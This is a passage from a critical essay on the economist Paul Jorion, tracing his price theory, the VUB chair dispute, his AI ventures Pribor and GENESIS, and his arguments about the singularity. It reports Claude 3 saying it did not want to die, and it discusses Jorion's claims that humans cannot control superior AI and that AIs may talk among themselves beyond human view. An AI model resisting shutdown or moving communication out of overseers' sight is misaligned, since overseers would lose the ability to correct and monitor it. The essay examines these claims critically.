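The blog and the newspaper columns also gave Jorion an audience for his own economics. Its central idea, which he had brought back from Houat, is that a price reflects the balance of power between buyer and seller. In the textbook account, the price settles where the quantity sellers offer equals the quantity buyers want. Jorion thinks this leaves out who the buyer and seller are. A fisherman whose catch will rot by tomorrow and who knows only one merchant has to take whatever price he is offered.

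He found support in Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the number of shoes exchanged for a house must correspond to the ratio of builder to shoemaker. As a formula:

```
shoes per house = builder / shoemaker
```

It isn't clear what Aristotle meant by the ratio of a builder to a shoemaker. Some readers think he was comparing their labour, and others their need for each other's goods, since he says a few lines later that need holds exchange together. Jorion thinks he was comparing their social standing, so that the person of higher rank gets the better terms. He made the argument in a 1999 article and at length in *Le prix* ("The price", 2010).

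The theory seems to fit subprime lending, where the weakest borrowers paid the highest rates, though ordinary economics also explains those rates by the borrowers' greater risk of default. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in the fish market as well. Both predict a higher price after a poor catch, the textbook account because fish is scarce and Jorion's because scarcity strengthens the fisherman's bargaining position. Testing his theory would require cases where power changed but scarcity did not, such as a merger of several merchants into one. Economists study such cases under the name of bargaining power or monopsony (a market with a single buyer), so Jorion's idea is less foreign to economics than he suggests.

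Jorion told Le Journal du médecin that economic theory contains neither speculators nor speculation, only rational participants. This is an exaggeration, because John Maynard Keynes, about whom Jorion later wrote a book, discussed speculation at length in his *General Theory*.

Jorion's best-known proposal, a ban on bets on price movements, also targets speculation. The ban would be part of a constitution for the economy. He points out that such bans were normal in the nineteenth century. France lifted its own in 1885. In an interview with Thomas (2011) of the Belgian daily *Le Soir*, Jorion said that some of the privileged might even agree to reform, as French aristocrats had on the night of 4 August 1789. He gave the investor Warren Buffett and the governor of the Bank of England as examples.

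Jorion's broader predictions have done less well than the one about subprime loans. *Le capitalisme à l'agonie* ("Capitalism in its death throes", 2011) describes capitalism as triumphant when the Berlin Wall fell and dying some twenty years later. In August 2012 a French blog on the American crisis, hosted by *Le Monde*, published a "statistical refutation" of the book. Events since then have supported the critic more than Jorion. Unemployment in the United States fell from about 9% in 2011 to under 4% in 2019, and capitalism has survived. Jorion could reply that capitalism is dying slowly, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

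In the 2013 interview, he compared the euro zone countries to a row of dominoes and called for a general default on their debts, with a temporary nationalisation of the banks. He said there was no other way out. No general default followed, and Ireland and Portugal left their rescue programmes within about a year.

### The chair in Brussels

His reputation also brought him invitations from institutions. According to his Les Rencontres Économiques speaker profile, *Paul Jorion*, he belonged to a high-level expert group on the future of the Belgian financial sector and to Attali's study group on the "positive economy". In November 2013 he addressed the European Parliament's economic committee on the euro zone and the interest rates its members paid.

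The biggest of these invitations came from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the city's Dutch-speaking university. In September 2011 its rector, Paul De Knop, started a project to create a chair on finance and ethics and put the law professor Michel Flamée in charge. Flamée's team approached Jorion. The university let him name the chair, and he chose "Stewardship of Finance" to express the idea of finance at the service of the community, as he explains in *The new "Stewardship of Finance" chair at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel* (Jorion, 2012).

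Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB chair promotes the stewardship of finance* (2012) reports that six insurance companies, among them Allianz, Ethias and AG Insurance, funded Jorion's chair. The plan was for five years of research and teaching. Jorion gave his inaugural lecture on 4 October 2012 and was to teach sixty hours in English that year.

The lectures covered the history of finance, law and ethics in business, and regulators. In spring 2015 he taught about the fall of Enron, the subprime crisis and the debts of the euro zone. His guests included establishment figures such as Luc Coene, governor of the National Bank of Belgium, and Monica Mächler, a former vice chair of the Swiss financial regulator's board. Representatives of two of the sponsoring insurers, P&V and Belfius, sat on his discussion panels, as did representatives of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

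Jorion's chair at VUB ended after three years. On 12 September 2015 the business daily *L'Écho* reported surprise at his removal. Ten days later, in *Chaire « Stewardship of Finance », VUB, reprise du cours le lundi 28 septembre*, Jorion (2015) told his readers that his course had been cancelled, so he would not resume teaching. The announcement followed his usual format, including the room number and a note that the course was open to the public.

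VUB then asked the labour tribunal to dissolve his contract on the ground that he was at fault. It is unclear why the university wanted him out. His views on finance may have been the reason, since insurers were funding him, but there is no evidence that they asked for his removal, and they had known his views when they agreed to fund him. The tribunal rejected VUB's request on 23 December 2016. Jorion asked his readers whether he should appeal anyway, and *L'Écho* reported in January 2017 that he felt wronged despite winning.

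## How did he return to AI, and what does he argue now?

Jorion returned to AI through his writing on human extinction. In *Le dernier qui s'en va éteint la lumière* ("The last one to leave turns out the light", 2016), he complained that people were responding to this threat feebly, almost in denial. He had published two more books on the theme by 2020. In November 2017 he gave a talk at TransVision, a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. A little over a year later, he posted about a *New York Times* article on a chess-playing machine under the heading "Are we unwittingly creating a new god?"

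Jorion told Ribot (2024), in *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent*, that he had felt all was lost until OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, when he said to himself that "the cavalry has arrived!" By then he had his own small AI company.

### Pribor

In *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024), an interview with the Belgian business daily L'Écho, Jorion said that some young Italians with a small laboratory in Milan came to see him in 2021. They told him that his work at British Telecom had been revolutionary and suggested applying for European Union funding. The application failed because, he said, the official in charge had not understood it. Manuel Guérin, a French businessman in the oil industry who read Jorion's blog, then took an interest, and they set up Pribor in June 2022. Elsewhere, Jorion refers to two Italian researchers and says they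 approached him in 2022.

In March 2024 the company had three people in Paris, one of them a researcher. Jorion told L'Écho that they had entirely recreated his old program with modern tools. The goal was to build "Self-Aware Machines" based on an understanding of the human psyche rather than on the probability that one word follows another.

Most of Pribor's public output is descriptions on Jorion's blog. One idea, "Combinatorial Magic", is a compact way of storing sentences. Jorion claims that any simple sentence fits without loss into three strings of at most 16 bytes each and a number from 0 to 255, using 175 times less memory. The total is up to 49 bytes, but "The cat ate the mouse" takes only 21 bytes as plain text, so the comparison is presumably with the long lists of numbers that LLMs use. Those lists are long because they also record how similar words are in meaning, which the three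 short strings do not.

A second idea, Contextual Hyper-Embedding, is meant to replace "attention", the mechanism an LLM uses to weigh the earlier words in a text when choosing the next one. It too is meant to save a lot of memory, but it is harder to tell whether a model using it would still write as well.

In mid-2025 Jorion announced that Pribor was joining the "battle" of the French municipal elections, and that autumn he said a "simulator of the future" called Impulse was due very soon. It isn't clear what became of either. There is no sign so far of a finished product, or of anyone outside the company comparing its methods with a rival's. Jorion once asked ChatGPT to explain what Pribor did and published the answer.

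### GENESIS

Jorion's most ambitious project, GENESIS, started in October 2025 as a programming language. A month later its scope was much wider, and Jorion (2025), in *GENESIS (Generative Environment for Novel Emergent Symbolic‑Integrative Systems). 4 definitions*, calls it a machine for predicting "where emergence will occur and what form it will take". Emergence here means any new order that arises without a plan, such as a galaxy forming from dust or a market from individual trades. Before the end of the year he announced that GENESIS was "fully operational", together with ANELLA-X, an extended version of his 1980s program that is supposed to track how a system represents itself.

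The fullest description dates from January 2026. In *PRIBOR*, Jorion (2026) gives every system a score, J, for how it is organised. The score combines the system's irregularity, how far its structure can be compressed into a pattern, how much it resembles known forms, and how much it lets an observer predict. He derives an efficiency factor, Φ, from the same components. It is roughly the predictability a system achieves relative to what its organisation requires.

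It helps to picture J as a hilly landscape with a marble rolling on it. The marble's position is the state of the system, and the valleys are stable forms. GENESIS recognises emergence only if four conditions hold at once:

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Φ crosses a threshold | The order is worth its cost |
| Two compression methods agree | Both find the same core structure |
| The gradient of J is close to zero | The marble is not on a slope |
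| The Hessian of J is positive definite | The ground rises in every direction, so this is a valley and not a hilltop |

GENESIS makes predictions by following changes in the landscape. For example, if a valley splits in two, a new form may be about to appear. This closely resembles ANELLA, in which speech also ran downhill.

The last two conditions are standard mathematics for a stable equilibrium, and a real marble at the bottom of a bowl meets them. Separating emergence from mere stability therefore depends mostly on the threshold and the compression methods. Jorion gives no value for the threshold and no full formula for J. He also lets ANELLA-X adjust the settings according to performance, which makes it easier to fit a result after the fact.

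He applies GENESIS to the rotation of galaxies, stock market bubbles, the plots of stories and the training of neural networks. He also says it explains why deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuses three to seven times faster in certain metals than classical theory allows. This last application at least comes with predictions about liquid indium and mercury that a laboratory could test.

The only check Jorion cites is an "audit" of the computer code by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An audit may find programming errors, but it can't show that galaxies or metals behave as the theory says. He cites no test by an outside physicist or economist. A dated forecast of a market crash would be an easy way to test the theory, and he made such a forecast in September 2008.

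Another post shows something of how he works. When a result came out too low, Jorion complained that what his AI assistant called "the honest way" was the loser's way, and insisted, "We need to fix the 22% underprediction!" He filed the post under "For Geeks only" and may have been half joking. But a model adjusted until it matches known data can still fail on new data, as the mortgage lenders' models did.

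### The singularity on a Tuesday

In *L'avènement de la Singularité* ("The advent of the singularity"), published by Textuel on 6 March 2024, Jorion argues that the singularity took place on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. He told L'Écho that it was the moment when AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence, thanks to its ability to program itself. He stressed to Ribot that people lose control of technology, which then develops on its own. These are separate claims, since a machine could surpass human intelligence without escaping human control.

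His main argument for AI self-improvement comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from games played by humans and beat the champions. A later program, AlphaGo Zero (which Jorion mistakenly calls AlphaZero, the name of its successor), learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. He concludes that progress speeds up once humans are no longer involved, and he expects the same when two AIs more intelligent than people start talking to each other. But Go is an unusually favourable case because every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can play millions of them and learn from each result, while a conversation about politics or medicine has no such score.

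The Belgian weekly Le Vif (2024) quotes another argument from the book, that AI progress will snowball because GPT-5 will have absorbed all of GPT-4's conversations with users who had become more capable by using GPT-4. This may well speed up AI development. But the machine isn't programming itself, because the process depends on millions of users and on OpenAI's staff, who choose the data and run the training.

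Jorion also relies on what impressed him and others. When a reader held up a poem by Jacques Prévert as something no machine could match, Jorion explained Prévert's method to the chatbot. He told L'Écho that its third attempt was better than the original, though he was the only judge. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, and Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, both of whom were shaken by how good the machines had become. Their testimony is stronger evidence than the poem because neither man had expected this so soon. It shows that something important had changed around 2023, but that is not enough to establish Jorion's date.

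GPT-4's abilities were very uneven. OpenAI's technical report placed it in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, but in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A system that programmed worse than nearly all the human contestants was not capable of improving itself.

The forecast has held up better than the date. In July 2025, little more than two years after GPT-4 came out, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both failed on the sixth, which a handful of the teenage contestants solved. AI has overtaken people at different times in different kinds of work, and in some it still hasn't, so any single date is arbitrary.

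Jorion cares about having been early here too. When a reader wrote in January 2025 that it was time to think about living with machines, Jorion (2025) replied in *Comprendre la « Singularité »* that everybody says this today, and pointed out with a wink when his book had come out. That same month he admitted that he was delaying his own research until the next GPT appeared, because the new model might make his efforts a waste. This small admission suggests he believes what he writes about being overtaken.

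### Is the machine conscious?

Jorion told L'Écho that he is convinced machines are already conscious. The interviewer cited the Belgian philosopher Luc de Brabandere, who holds that a computer can simulate discomfort but can't feel it. Jorion answered that this was true until GPT-4, and offered the Prévert poem as evidence. The poem doesn't answer the objection, because a machine might write a fine poem about grief without feeling any.

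His blog has a more interesting answer, below the interview. A reader had argued from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory that a machine would need "primary" consciousness, the kind people share with animals, before it could have the "higher-order" kind that comes with language. Someone, presumably Jorion, replied that consciousness happened to evolve in this order but doesn't have to develop that way, and that LLMs went straight to the higher-order kind by learning language. The point about evolution is fair, but the claim about LLMs assumes that they are conscious, which the reader doubted.

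Le Vif contrasted the book with the views of the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven, who completely rejects the idea of a conscious machine. Its reviewer, Gérald Papy, ended by quoting Jorion's hope that people, no longer the most intelligent beings, will turn to empathy and mutual help, and drily asked why anyone should worry. In *A review of « L'avènement de la Singularité »*, Jorion (2024) posted a much friendlier discussion by two synthetic voices from Google's NotebookLM.

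### The Prince and the honest man

Jorion worried about work, and thought the jobs of intellectual workers and creators were most at risk. He repeated his 2012 proposal for a "Sismondi tax" on the wealth machines create. It is named after the Swiss economist Sismondi, who argued that a worker replaced by a machine should receive an income from it for life. The money would make essentials such as housing, food and local transport free for everyone. Jorion cited a British study that estimated this would cost a third as much as a universal income.

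Jorion has little patience with the fear that AI will exterminate people. In *The Prince and the Honest Man Facing the Singularity*, Jorion (2024) blames it on the gloom of a species that has never got over discovering death. He finds the best-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, completely ridiculous. But Bostrom's machine is dangerous because people are in the way of its badly chosen goal, not because it hates them or thinks them vermin. Jorion's explanation of the fear doesn't address that argument.

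In the same essay, Jorion offers a theory about why OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, only to take him back four days later. He supposes the real quarrel was over whether to tell the public about the singularity. He casts the board as Machiavelli's Prince, who keeps control by keeping secrets, and Altman as the "honest man" of classical French literature, who wants openness. As evidence, he cites two remarks Altman made within about a day. In one, Altman wondered whether OpenAI had made a tool or a creature. In the other, he said he had recently seen the "veil of ignorance" pushed back.

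A chief executive promoting his company at public events might easily say such things. The roles Jorion assigns also fit poorly with the board's stated complaint, which he quotes, that Altman had not been consistently candid. Jorion argues that his hypothesis becomes more probable if it makes sense of the affair, but a dispute about safety or candour makes sense of it just as well.

He had GPT-4 write long passages of the essay, including the Prince's point of view, the honest man's, and a guess at what Paul Jorion would say.

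### A covenant in place of control

In 2024 Jorion still called regulation crucial, though he despaired of how slowly parliaments work. By the time of his next book he had largely given up on control. Palgrave Macmillan published *Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* in the summer of 2026, and it seems to have had no reviews so far. Jorion, in *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, sets out the case, which comes down to this:

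1. Machines may already be more intelligent than people, and if not, they probably will be.
2. People cannot keep control of something much more intelligent than themselves.
3. Human survival will therefore depend on whether the machines stay well disposed towards people.
4. So people should seek a covenant with them, a lasting relationship based on mutual expectations and trust.

Some leading researchers reject the vocabulary of the first premise. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) is an interview with one of the founders of modern machine learning, who calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and considers its dominance in discussions of AI very harmful. Jordan attributes much of the alarm to naive young people in Silicon Valley. That may explain the tone of the debate, but it isn't evidence of how capable the machines will become, and the premise is easier to defend now than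 when Jorion started.

The second premise is more doubtful. Jorion borrows Hinton's observation that there is only one clear case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. But the baby succeeds because evolution gave mothers a strong urge to look after their children, and Hinton himself has concluded that developers should try to build something like a maternal instinct into AI. Developers choose what a model learns from and what behaviour to reward, and they can test it and start again. They do this imperfectly and may later lose the ability, but what they do during training could decide whether there is any goodwill to rely on afterwards.

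Another difficulty with the covenant is that both sides need a reason to keep it. Jorion points out that relations between unequal powers have usually become stable when coexistence suited both better than conflict. In those cases the weaker side had something to offer or could do some damage. It is hard to say what people could offer a machine that surpasses them at everything. Jorion's own theory of prices raises the same doubt, since in it the weaker side gets the worse terms.

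In *AIs and humans*, Jorion calls the relationship he hopes for *philia*, Aristotle's word for friendship, and describes it as "unbalanced" yet genuine. Aristotle allowed for friendship between unequals, but he wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it becomes impossible when the distance is too great, as between people and gods. Jorion compares AI to a god, so this limit poses a problem for his argument.

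In *Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, Jorion (2026) argues that intelligence arises from the connection between minds and is not something an individual mind possesses. Care for each other would then be a "structural necessity" and not just a moral hope, because a mind that cut itself off would lose part of its intelligence. Even if this is right, it only shows that an AI needs other minds, which could be other AIs.

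### Not worth talking to

In 2026, Jorion most fears that AIs will become indifferent to people. He thinks they may find it more efficient to communicate with each other, in exchanges too fast and complex for people to follow, and may gradually come to regard humanity as negligible. This brings him closer to Bostrom's paperclip story than he would probably like, although the machines he imagines ignore people rather than use up what people need to live.

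In support, Jorion says he asked AI systems about this possibility and "they readily acknowledged it". But chatbots agree with many suggestions. They learn from human writing, which is full of stories about machines that outgrow their makers, and their training often rewards answers that users like. If he had asked whether AIs would always value human conversation, they might well have agreed with that too. Records of what AI systems do when they work together without a human in the conversation would be better evidence.

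He does this in much of his recent work. In spring 2024 he publicised Claude 3's statements that it was conscious and did not want to die, and in late 2025 he published an article by ChatGPT 5.1 on its own "proto-consciousness". He asked an OpenAI model how the AI researcher François Chollet would criticise the manuscript of the new book. In autumn 2025 he discussed with ChatGPT whether humanity had been the "disposable scaffolding" of a universe that was becoming conscious. This is a fairly harmless way to think aloud, and Jorion usually says which words come from a machine. But a chatbot's answers build on the ideas in the question, so its agreement gives little extra support to what he already believed.

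The best part of his argument is its practical proposal. To keep the conversation going, he wants developers to design AI systems that people can still understand, even when the systems' internal workings far exceed human reasoning. He says this was already an explicit aim of ANELLA. It was certainly easier to achieve there, and he doesn't explain how to do it in a system the size of an LLM. The covenant was meant to replace control, but for now it still requires some, because the proposal depends on people being able to decide how the machines are built.
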